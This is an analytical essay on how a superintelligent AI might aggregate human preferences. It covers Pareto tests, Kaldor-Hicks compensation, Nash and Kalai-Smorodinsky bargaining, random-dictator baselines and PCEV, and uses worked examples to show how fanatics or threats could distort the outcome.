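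Davidad's test compares outcomes with a baseline instead of ranking them all, so it avoids cycles, but it can still conflict with liberty. If the baseline is that nobody reads the book, Prude can veto Lewd reading it in private. If the baseline is what happens when each man decides for himself, Lewd reads it. Giving the book to Prude instead is then a Pareto improvement, so an AI looking for improvements would do that, even though Prude would choose not to read it.

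A decent reply is that this isn't illiberal at all, because people often give up rights by agreement, and the passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes the two men as agreeing that Prude alone will read the book. But an AI that infers from their preferences that they would agree hasn't obtained their agreement. Sen and Williams also argued that the strength of a desire doesn't settle its moral importance. Someone may care more about what another person reads than about what he reads himself, but the other person's reading is outside his own life. They thought that if rights matter in themselves, we may have to reject the Pareto principle.

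Redefining freedom doesn't necessarily avoid Sen's paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, on which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List (2004) showed in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this idea is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Does Cederborg's rule avoid the contradiction?

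Cederborg claimed that giving everyone influence over preferences about themselves doesn't create contradictions, because people would influence which preferences the AI adopts, not outcomes. He had reason to consider Sen's theorem, since he recommended it to Randall as related literature.

His claim holds for Prude and Lewd. Suppose neither man approves of the other's wish about him, and neither wish counts as concern for well-being. The AI then has to consider only Prude's wish not to read the book and Lewd's wish to read it, and it can satisfy both by giving the book to Lewd. More generally, the AI can ask, for each preference, whether the people concerned approve. As long as their answers are fixed, this produces a definite list of preferences, and the answers cannot contradict anything.

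But the AI avoids Sen's cycle only because it no longer applies the Pareto principle to people's original preferences. Both men would still prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd. Anyone who adopts Cederborg's rule therefore has to accept that the AI may choose one outcome even when everyone would prefer another.

Preferences and outcomes also stop being separate if people think ahead. Suppose the AI adds up whatever preferences it adopts and picks the option with the highest total. Prude values reading the book himself at −1 and Lewd reading it at −3. Lewd values reading it himself at 2 and Prude reading it at 4. Each man decides whether to let the other's wish about him count.

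| Prude lets Lewd's wish count? | Lewd lets Prude's wish count? | Who reads the book | What it is really worth to Prude | What it is really worth to Lewd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Lewd | −3 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Prude | −1 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Prude | −1 | 4 |

Lewd never does better by approving, so Prude expects him to refuse. Prude therefore lets Lewd's wish count and reads the book himself, because otherwise Lewd would read it. Both men prefer this to Lewd reading it, and Prude has had a real say. But he approves only to prevent something he thinks is worse, and he would refuse if he expected Lewd to approve. So whether Prude "would approve" depends on what the designers have him assume about Lewd.

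Threats could defeat the rule too, as they could with waivers of well-being, because Cara's approval doesn't protect her if Ben can frighten her into giving it.

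## Loosening the requirement when no outcome passes

If a few people with absolute objections rule out every plan, an AI following Davidad's phrase "as close as possible" would look for the plan closest to a fair Pareto improvement. But *A list of core AI safety problems* gives no measure of closeness, and the obvious measures rank plans differently.

In a group of 1,000 people, two plans would each benefit most members. One person would lose 100 points under Plan V, while 300 people would lose 0.1 points each under Plan W.

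| Measure | Plan V | Plan W | Which is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of losers | 1 | 300 | V |
| Largest loss | 100 | 0.1 | W |
| Total loss | 100 | 30 | W |

Of these measures, only the number of losers avoids comparing one person's points with another's. If we measured Plan V's loser on a scale 10,000 times smaller, her loss would be 0.01 and Plan V would be closer on every measure, though her life would be the same. But counting losers ignores how much they lose. A plan that enslaves one person for the benefit of the other 999 has only one loser, so by this count no failing plan is closer to passing.

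Counting losers also treats Bob and Cara alike, since there is one loser whether the AI spares Cara or tortures her to satisfy Bob. The other two measures can distinguish these cases only if somebody decides how much Bob loses when she is spared. If his absolute objection counts as an infinite loss, torturing Cara comes closer to a Pareto improvement than sparing her, unless her objection to torture is absolute too.

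### Compensation that the winners could pay

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that leave some people worse off. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that a change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay anything. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought that whether the landowners should get compensation was a political question, which economists had no special authority to answer.

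Suppose the gains and losses under Plan V are all in money, so one person loses $100 and the other 999 gain $1 each. The 999 could give her $101 in total, about 10 cents each, and everyone would come out ahead. Plan V passes because they could pay her, even if they never do. But if they keep their money, she is still $100 poorer.

The Kaldor–Hicks test is weaker than the Pareto test only when payment isn't feasible. An AI that can arrange the payment could include it in the plan, which would then be an ordinary Pareto improvement. A plan that Gregg, Jeff or Bob objects to would also fail the Kaldor–Hicks test, because they would refuse any amount of compensation.

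### A move and its reversal can both pass

In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. With wheat and cotton as the goods, Ann and Ben would both rather have one unit of each than two units of either.

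| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| After the change | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |
| After the change, if Ben gave Ann 1 cotton | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | 1 cotton |
| Before the change, if Ann gave Ben 1 wheat | 1 wheat | 1 wheat, 1 cotton |

The change passes because Ben could give Ann one unit of cotton, which would leave her better off than before and him no worse off. But once the change has happened, undoing it passes too. Ann would get her second unit of wheat back and could give it to Ben, who would prefer one unit of each good to his two units of cotton. An AI that relied on this test could make and undo the change forever.

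Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and its reversal fail it. But *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* uses a diagram to show that three successive changes can each pass this stricter test even though a direct change from the first situation to the last fails it. The last situation can even be worse for everyone than the first, as in this example.

| | What Ann and Ben get | What they could get by redistribution |
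|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5 | Nothing else |
| First revision | 9, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Second revision | 1, 7 | 10, 2 |
| Third revision | 4, 4 | 2, 8 |

The first revision passes because 6, 6 is better for both than 5, 5. The second passes because 10, 2 is better than 9, 1, and the third because 2, 8 is better than 1, 7. None of the reversals passes. For example, undoing the second revision could give Ben only 1 or 6, and he already has 7. Yet both people go from 5 to 4, because nobody pays the compensation that justified each step.

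According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test that compares every distribution possible before the change with every distribution possible afterwards. The second revision would fail because it offers nothing as good for both as 6, 6. The first would still pass, although Ben falls from 5 to 1.

Lozada (2021) showed that in an economy with production, a single change that increases the supply of goods passes Kaldor's original test even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a pair of shoes, and a plan replaces them with three left shoes for Ann and three right shoes for Ben. The plan passes because the new shoes make three pairs that they could share, but if they don't share them, neither has a pair to wear.

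Reversals may be rare in ordinary policy. Just and colleagues first argued that, when production possibilities stay fixed, reversals require a good that people want less of as they get richer. They corrected this in *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (2013), but still thought reversals very unlikely, because one person's luxury would have to be the other's necessity and vice versa. This is reassuring for policies on roads and farm subsidies, but less so for plans that determine how heretics live, because people may want opposite things.

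### Whether the losers would get paid

Reversals like Coleman's disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. But Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) noted in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that compensation can be expensive once the cost of arranging it is included. A government has to find the losers, work out what each of them lost and reject false claims. An AI that could read preferences might do this much more cheaply, but it would still need to forecast each person's baseline, and it couldn't compensate people the plan had killed.

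One defence of not compensating a project's losers is that they will gain from later projects. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, simulated portfolios of up to 100 public projects, each worth more than it cost. Randomly chosen people received the benefits, and everyone shared the costs according to American income tax brackets. With about 20 projects or more, roughly 90% of people came out ahead. The share levelled off there because the top tenth of earners paid about 70% of the costs.

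This defence works only if there are many separate decisions and the losers aren't always the same people. Suppose each decision gives a person a 50% chance of gaining 3 points and a 50% chance of losing 1. After one decision, half the population is worse off. After 20 independent decisions, fewer than 1% are, but if the same people lose every time, half are still worse off. A superintelligence that settles the future with a single plan is much more like one decision than like 20.

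### Supermajorities and small losses

A supermajority rule would accept a plan if, say, 99% of people were no worse off. This would let the AI overrule rare objectors like Bob and villagers who hold out for a bigger payment. The table shows how many people each threshold leaves unprotected in a population of eight billion.

| Share who must be no worse off | People the AI may leave worse off |
|---|---|
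| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| Two thirds | About 2.7 billion |

A threshold lets the AI override any small enough group, whether its members are fanatics or the fanatics' victims. A nation of five million is less than 0.1% of humanity, so under a 99.9% rule the AI could take everything its people own and give it to everyone else. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg warned that if delegates simply voted, without acting as if chance would settle the result, any solid majority could do anything to everyone else. A higher threshold only makes the exposed minority smaller. A threshold also might not let any plan pass. If more than 1% of people share Ann's belief that humans should never hand their future to a machine, a 99% rule still rejects every plan that hands it over.

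A requirement that tolerates only small losses still protects individuals from large ones. If each person may lose up to 0.1 points, Plan W passes and Plan V fails. But an AI could then take a dollar from every human being and give eight billion dollars to its developer, and a dollar matters far more to someone who lives on two dollars a day than to most readers of this report. Small losses could also add up over many revisions, unless the AI compared each revision with the original baseline. Bob's objection would still stand, because it isn't small.

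Designers might also tolerate a small risk of loss. For tasks in general, Davidad suggested giving a system no extra credit for pushing its chance of success above a reasonable level, such as 98%, because the system could always raise that chance further by gaining power. In a Pareto test, the 98% could be the chance that nobody loses, which is a demanding requirement, or each person's separate chance of not losing. The second version would allow a plan that was certain to harm 160 million people, as long as nobody could tell in advance who they would be.

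### Cederborg's prediction

Cederborg predicted that loosening the test would lead to terrible outcomes. If designers counted only a group small enough for some plan to pass, he expected people like Bob who can just barely be satisfied to dominate the result. They would mostly demand control over the conditions other people live under, rather than resources. He thought many people outside the group would find the outcome worse than extinction. He expected the same kind of people to dominate if designers counted everybody but relaxed the rules until some plan passed. Under a Pareto test, fanatics get their power from their vetoes rather than from the imagined lottery, as they do in PCEV.

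We can test the prediction on a group of nine ordinary people and four fanatics. The heretics are outside the group. The AI would be worth 10 points to each ordinary member, but each of them dislikes cruelty and loses 0.3 points for every unit of punishment the heretics suffer, so they will accept up to 33 units. The fanatics will accept the AI only if the heretics suffer at least 10, 20, 30 and 40 units respectively. The designers remove the most demanding fanatic first.

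| Demands of the fanatics still in the group | Least punishment they all accept | Change for each ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 40 | −2, so no plan passes |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 30 | +1 |
| 10 and 20 | 20 | +4 |
| 10 | 10 | +7 |
| None | 0 | +10 |

If the designers stop as soon as a plan passes, the fanatic who demands 30 determines what happens to the heretics, even though the other eleven members would all have accepted 20. The ordinary members keep only one of their ten points. Cederborg predicted this. Greater abundance makes the problem worse, because if the AI were worth 100 points to each ordinary member, they would accept up to 333 units, and much more extreme fanatics could stay in the group.

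The result needs several assumptions:

- The designers stop shrinking the group as soon as something passes. If they removed all four fanatics, nobody would demand punishment.
- The fanatics accept only punishment. If the one who demands 30 would settle for a thousand cakes, a rich AI could give him those, and the ordinary members would prefer it.
- The ordinary members will tolerate some cruelty in return for a gain. If one of them refused to allow any, the designers could remove her and the most demanding fanatic, or they could remove all four fanatics. If they wanted to keep the group as large as possible, they would remove her.
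- The heretics have no protection.

The last assumption seems to fail if everyone counts, but a loosened rule can still leave heretics unprotected. For example, a group of 1,000 people might include 11 fanatics, one heretic named Cara, and 988 others who don't care enough about her to give up their own gains. The table uses the own-lights standard for each person.

| | 11 fanatics | Cara | 988 others | Losers | 99% rule |
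|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X: the AI improves everyone's life | Worse | Better | Better | 11 | Fails |
| Plan Y: the AI tortures Cara and helps the others | Better | Worse | Better | 1 | Passes |

Plan Y is also closer to a Pareto improvement if we measure closeness by the number of losers. If half the population were heretics, torturing them would create 500 losers, and Plan X would be closer. The prediction therefore works best when the people who hate a minority outnumber it. Harris's survey suggests that this is plausible.

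### Keeping the well-being test strict

Designers could loosen only one half of Davidad's standard. They could require that no plan lower anyone's well-being, including people outside the group, and apply a supermajority rule only to what people prefer by their own lights. Plan Y would then fail because it harms Cara. In the shrunken group, every plan that punishes heretics would fail too. Plan X would pass if the supermajority threshold were 98%, assuming the fanatics' anger didn't make their lives worse overall.

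This seems like the least dangerous way to loosen the standard, but it gives up unanimous consent and depends on a theory of well-being that some people will reject. It also doesn't guarantee that any outcome will pass. With a 99% threshold, the 11 fanatics would still block Plan X and Cara would stay ill, but they couldn't get the AI to torture her in exchange for their agreement.

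## Dividing the gains fairly

More than one plan can pass the Pareto test, so people still have to choose among them. Plans C and D from the first section both pass, though Plan D gives all the gains to Ann. Davidad wanted to settle such choices with a Nash bargaining solution relative to a random dictator. The Nash solution is a formula for dividing gains, and the random dictator is the disagreement point from which they are measured. Most of the problems with this approach come from the disagreement point.

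### The Nash bargaining solution

Let u₁ be what the first person gets from an outcome and d₁ what she would get without a deal, and likewise for everyone else. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below their disagreement point, the Nash solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 to divide. The table gives the product for several divisions, first when neither gets anything without a deal, and then when Ann would get 40 anyway.

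| Ann | Ben | Product from (0, 0) | Product from (40, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | **2,500** | 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | **900** |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 800 |

From (0, 0) they split the money evenly. From (40, 0) Ann keeps her 40 and they split the other 60, so she ends up with 70 and Ben with 30.

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, an article from 1950, derived this rule from a few general assumptions. For two people, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

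- **Efficiency.** No available outcome is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
- **Symmetry.** If the two people are in identical positions, they get the same.
- **Scale invariance.** Measuring one person's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that nobody would have chosen anyway doesn't change the outcome.

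The proof uses scale invariance to measure utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). If the two people can also agree on lotteries, no available outcome gives them more than 2 in total, because a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and otherwise (1, 1) would have a higher product than (1, 1). The set of all outcomes with a total of 2 or less is symmetric between the two people, so efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from it. The available outcomes all belong to this larger set and include (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is the right choice from them too.

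The Nash solution fits well with the Pareto criterion because it is scale-invariant. Multiplying all of Cara's gains by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the ranking doesn't change. The formula still ranks Plan C above Plan D, because measured from the baseline, Plan C scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and Plan D scores 9 × 0 × 0 = 0.

If even one person can't gain from any admissible plan, the product of everyone's gains is zero for every plan, so it can't be used to rank them. Among eight billion people there may well be someone like that, such as a hermit who already has all he wants. Designers would have to leave him out of the product and rely on the Pareto test to protect him.

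Avoiding comparisons between people can also lead to unfair divisions. Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting $100. Ann is rich and values every dollar equally, while Ben is poor and values his first few dollars most, so that his utility is the square root of what he gets. If Ann gets x dollars, the product of their utilities is x√(100 − x), which is highest when Ann gets about $67 and Ben about $33. Ben gets less because his first few dollars matter most to him. Most people would think that his need should count in his favour, but giving him more because of it requires comparing how much money matters to each of them.

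### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The fourth condition is the most controversial. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) mentions an old objection to it, that if the most a player could hope for changes, her aspirations change, and perhaps the bargain should too. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the fourth condition with monotonicity, which roughly means that better options for a person shouldn't leave her with less. It proves that the resulting four axioms lead to a different unique solution for two people.

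The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of their maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A person's maximum gain is the most they could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100, they get nothing if they don't agree, and Ben can't use more than 50. Ann's maximum is then 100 and Ben's is 50, so equal fractions give her about 67 and him about 33. The Nash solution gives them 50 each with or without Ben's limit, because the limit only rules out divisions that give him more than 50.

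In that example the Nash solution looks fairer, because Ben loses nothing for having modest needs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looks fairer in the next example, where Ann and Ben can choose any of the listed outcomes or a lottery over them, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

| Available outcomes (Ann, Ben) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |
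| The same, plus (100, 70) | 100, 70 | 77, 77 |

With the new option, Ben could get more than before for any given benefit to Ann. Yet the Nash solution gives him five points less, because Ann's gain of 25 raises the product. If a more capable AI adds options like this one, Ben has a reason to prefer the less capable AI. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this problem for two people, but extending it to billions requires further assumptions.

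### A lottery among the plans that pass

One could also skip the bargaining, draw one person by lot and carry out her favourite among the admissible plans. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and nobody has a reason to lie about her favourite, because the plan she names is the one carried out if she is drawn.

A lottery over who chooses the plan misses good compromises. Suppose the admissible plans offer Ann and Ben gains of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10). Ann would pick the first and Ben the last, so the lottery is worth 5 to each of them on average, and one of them will get nothing. Davidad's proposal uses the lottery only as a disagreement point. The compromise gives each person 2 more than the lottery's average of 5, for a product of 2 × 2 = 4, and both people accept it.

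The draw also needs a rule for ties. If two plans are equally good for Ann but only one of them helps Ben, Ann's preferences don't determine which she would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noted that the value of the lottery then isn't well defined, and set the problem aside. An obvious fix is to let the next person drawn break the tie.

Bargaining can still leave the outcome to chance, though. If Ann and Ben value money in proportion to its amount, tossing a coin for the whole 100 gives each an expected gain of 50. The product of their expected gains is then 2,500, the same as for an even split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, writing about one person torn between moral theories, counted this as a defect. They doubted that somebody who wants to split a donation between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. The same doubt applies when two people divide money, since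 the toss leaves one of them with nothing.

The number of decisions settled in one bargain also matters. Suppose Ann cares a lot about where a hospital goes and a little about where a road goes, and Ben is the other way round. Ann gains 9.5 points if she gets her way on the hospital and loses 9.5 if she doesn't, while the road is worth only half a point to her either way. Ben's points are the reverse. If they bargain over each issue separately, with the worst result for each of them as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a coin toss both times, and each gains zero points on average. If they bargain over both together, Ann gets her way on the hospital and Ben on the road, and each gains 9 points. This example is adapted from one that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used to show the same effect in bargaining between two moral theories. An AI that divided the gains one decision at a time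 could therefore waste most of them.

### What a fanatic gains from an unrestricted lottery

When real people negotiate, a particular outcome follows if they fail to agree. When an AI only imagines a negotiation, its designers have to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely compelling choice. One candidate is the worst result available to each person, but this lets an option nobody wants affect the bargain. If Ann and Ben are dividing 100 and someone adds an option worth 0 to Ann and −60 to Ben, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −60), and Ben's share falls from 50 to 20.

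Picking a dictator at random limits the draw to outcomes that somebody would choose. This seems safer, but some people would choose terrible things. Suppose Ann, an ordinary person, is dividing a pie with a fanatic, and the pie is worth 1 to either of them. If Ann wins the draw, she takes the pie. If the fanatic wins, he takes the pie and also inflicts harm S on her, though this gives him almost no pleasure.

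1. The lottery is worth (1 − S)/2 to Ann and 1/2 to the fanatic.
2. Sharing the pie without harm is worth 1 in total, so a deal creates 1 − (1 − S)/2 − 1/2 = S/2.
3. The Nash solution gives each of them half of that, S/4, on top of what the lottery is worth.
4. Ann therefore gets (1 − S)/2 + S/4 = 1/2 − S/4.

| Harm S | Lottery's value to Ann | What Ann gets | What the fanatic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
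| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

He gets the whole pie once S reaches 2, even though he hurts no one and hardly cares whether he does. If S keeps growing, he eventually gets to hurt her as well. Suppose each unit of harm is worth 0.001 to him. Once S passes about 500, the product is highest when he gets the whole pie and inflicts some of the harm. At S = 1,000, they agree on about 250 units of harm.

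Davidad clarified that the dictator may only choose among Pareto improvements. This rules out harming Ann, which would leave her below the baseline, so S returns to 0. The older proposal, PCEV, has no such restriction.

### From a parliament of moral theories to PCEV

Nick Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 as a way for one person to decide what to do when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. He developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord and sketched it informally in 2009. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the full account. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote.

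Newberry and Ord favoured proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This prevents a theory with 51% of the delegates from deciding everything, and gives all delegates a reason to look for compromises. They distinguished it from a random dictator because the delegates bargain before the draw, so they may well vote for a compromise instead of their own favourites.

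In one example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of the hundred delegates in her parliament think only human welfare matters and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other sixty strongly oppose pork, and ten of them strongly oppose clams too. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, so the parliament probably settles on it.

A real draw could still pick an option that almost everyone hates. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that chance will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can assume they never find out, as real politicians soon would.

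Yudkowsky adapted the moral parliament for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), with delegates representing people instead of moral theories. According to Arbital, he hoped that a small group could protect animals because delegates in this model can use their limited influence on what they care about most.

The substitution changes more than it seems to. As *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out, it would be very surprising if someone put credence in a moral theory that wanted to hurt another of her theories. It is no surprise at all that some people want to hurt other people. Cederborg's thought experiment shows what happens then:

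1. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic, and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible.
2. All delegates act as if chance will settle the vote, so even a few votes for maximum punishment seem to carry some risk of it.
3. The heretics' delegates would rather accept a lesser punishment than run that risk.
4. The fanatics' delegates would rather have a near-certain lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum.
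5. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out, although nobody ever drew lots.

The lesser punishment only has to be much better than the worst thing a superintelligence could think of. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, whom that heretic cares about as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

The fourth step is essential because there would be no deal if the fanatics insisted on maximum punishment. Each side would vote for its favourite option, and the heretics' option would win because it would get the most votes. So the fanatics who gain power in PCEV are those who want something appalling but will settle for slightly less.

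The bargain can also set victims against each other. In a variation, half of the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to punish the rest. Those heretics can protect themselves only by accepting. The same problem arises in animal protection. Cederborg compared an activist who opposes all suffering with one who thinks that people who still choose meat after careful reflection deserve to be punished. The second activist gets far more influence because he can offer to give up the terrible punishment he wants.

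### Yudkowsky's numbers

In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the CEV article agreeing with Cederborg that the random-dictator baseline gives "an outsized and potentially fatal amount of power" to people who sincerely want to invert what others want. He considered this more than enough reason not to use that baseline, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't fit to implement CEV.

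In his example, 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to ordinary people, an empty future 0 and hell −100. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

Ordinary people would therefore accept a future worth nothing to them, since 0 is better than −0.01. Yudkowsky concluded that the 1% could "steal the entire future".

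But −0.01 is the least that ordinary people would accept, and they might get more. We can calculate how much with a version of the Nash formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used for moral theories. It raises each side's gain to the power of its weight, which here is its share of the population. Suppose the fanatics mainly want resources, as in the pie example. The lottery is worth −0.01 to ordinary people and 0.01 to the fanatics, so a deal that avoids hell creates a total gain of 1. Ordinary people, who are 99% of the population, get 99% of that gain and end up with −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98.

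More generally, if fanatics make up a share q of the population and hell is S times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary people get 1 − q − q²S. This formula holds until they have nothing left to give up.

| Share of fanatics q | Badness of hell S | Lottery's value to ordinary people | Deal if the fanatics mainly want resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
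| 1% | 9,900 | −98.01 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | −0.0001 | 0.9998 |

If the fanatics want only harm, the outcome is much worse. Suppose their satisfaction rises in proportion to the suffering they cause, so they gain a point for each point ordinary people lose. A deal then creates no gains to share, and the only deal both sides would accept gives ordinary people exactly what the lottery is worth to them. With Yudkowsky's numbers, that is −0.01, a future slightly worse than nothing.

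Cederborg's conclusion therefore holds for fanatics like those in his thought experiment, but it overstates the danger from people who would happily take galaxies instead. PCEV doesn't specify a formula for the bargain, so even the second group could do better than 2%. Cederborg thought the flaw probably meant that PCEV was no longer an option for governments or companies.

### Bounded utilities, rare fanatics and redesigned minds

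Some readers believed the thought experiment depended on unrealistic preferences. One commenter compared it to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets you to hand over your wallet by threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. If people's utilities are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get for them, the lesser and the maximum punishment are almost equally bad, and the heretics have no reason to accept the lesser one.

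Cederborg agreed that the deal would fall through if the two punishments were about equally bad, but he expected a superintelligence to always find something far worse than any punishment a human could imagine. He also denied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, resembles Pascal's mugging, and he seems right. Bounding utility avoids the problem only if the bound is low enough. With 1% of fanatics, the lottery has negative expected value for ordinary people as soon as hell is more than 99 times as bad as heaven is good, and a bounded utility function with a minimum of −1,000 still allows that.

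Another commenter said that true fanatics are rare, so their votes count for little. Rarity helps, especially against fanatics who want resources, because what they get depends on the square of their share. If there are 100 times fewer of them, hell has to be 10,000 times worse for them to gain the same extra amount from it. For the same fall in the number of fanatics who want only harm, hell has to be only 100 times worse. In Harris's survey, more than one respondent in ten consistently endorsed eternal torment for those who deserve it, so anyone who expects far fewer than 1% to do so is relying on reflection to change people's minds. The commenter guessed that nobody would support eternal torture after reflection.

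The same commenter suggested that advanced minds might not suffer as intensely as we do. Evolution may have made our worst pain much stronger than our greatest pleasure, whereas engineers could design minds for which the two are about equal. S would then be about 1, and having 1% fanatics would reduce the lottery's value only to 0.98. But a fanatic who won the lottery would control everything, including which minds exist. He would have no reason to choose minds that suffer mildly, and he could undo any earlier redesign. The commenter wasn't very confident of either reply.

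### Majority rule instead of chance

The most direct fix is to stop pretending that chance decides the vote and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. A 1% minority then has no way to threaten the others, but a united 51% no longer needs to bargain, which is the danger Cederborg warned about.

In ordinary politics, a majority that mildly wants to persecute a minority usually leaves it alone, because persecution risks unrest or civil war. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* notes that a powerful AI removes that risk. Suppose both groups want a pie worth 1, and hurting the minority would be worth 0.1 to the majority and −100 to the minority.

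| Who gets their way | Majority (51%) | Minority (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.1 | −100 |
| Minority | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery between the two | 0.56 | −50.51 |

Under majority rule, the minority gets −100 so that the majority can gain 0.1. If the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, the majority should accept any deal worth more than 0.56 to it, such as two thirds of the pie and no cruelty. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* therefore says that the majority would back down instantly.

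That is right about the cruelty but too optimistic about the rest of the bargain. The minority would give up the whole pie to avoid the lottery, and the weighted Nash formula gives all of it to the majority. So the majority still gains from its mild wish to hurt people, as the fanatic did. The lottery protects minorities from being ignored, but it also rewards anyone who would do something terrible after winning, whatever the size of their group.

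Restricting the lottery to plans that leave nobody below the baseline fixes both problems in this example. Neither side can choose cruelty, so the minority can do no worse than the baseline and can hold out for about half of the pie. But the restriction also gives every person a veto, and the example of Gregg, Jeff and Bob illustrates that drawback.

### Threats and genuine hostility

The fanatics in these examples really do want to hurt people. Someone without that desire can also gain by threatening harm, but the two problems have different remedies.

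Nash built threats into his theory in 1953. In that version, each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and those commitments set the disagreement point. If Ann and Ben are dividing a sum T that they can split however they like, the solution gives Ann

(T + d_A − d_B) / 2,

where d_A and d_B are what the two of them would get if both carried out their threats. Ann therefore gains from any threat that would hurt Ben more than it hurts her. The table assumes that T is 100 and that Ben makes no threats.

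| Ann's threat | Cost to Ann | Cost to Ben | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Stop trading with him | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Burn down his barn | 10 | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Start a feud | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |

If Ben can threaten Ann's barn at the same cost, the threats cancel out and they are back to 50 each. But both are now committed to carrying out their threats, and one misunderstanding could destroy both barns.

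In the model, the threat works because Ann has bound herself to carry it out, even though burning the barn would cost her 10. If her choice couldn't influence Ben's behaviour, she would leave the barn alone, the disagreement point would stay at (0, 0), and they would split the money evenly. The "ROSE value", discussed in posts on LessWrong, is an attempt at a general way to divide gains that resists threats.

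The same test doesn't work against a fanatic, who would burn the barn even if he couldn't influence anyone, because seeing it burn is worth more than 10 to him. One of Cederborg's commenters argued that nobody should gain from deliberately trying to harm others. A threat-resistant rule stops Ann from gaining this way, but to stop the fanatic, the designers need something else, such as a baseline that rules out burning barns or a decision to ignore his wish.

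As in the cake example, a rule that gives weight to sincere hostility rewards people for acquiring it. If Ann's threats no longer work, she could instead build digital minds that really would burn down Ben's barn.
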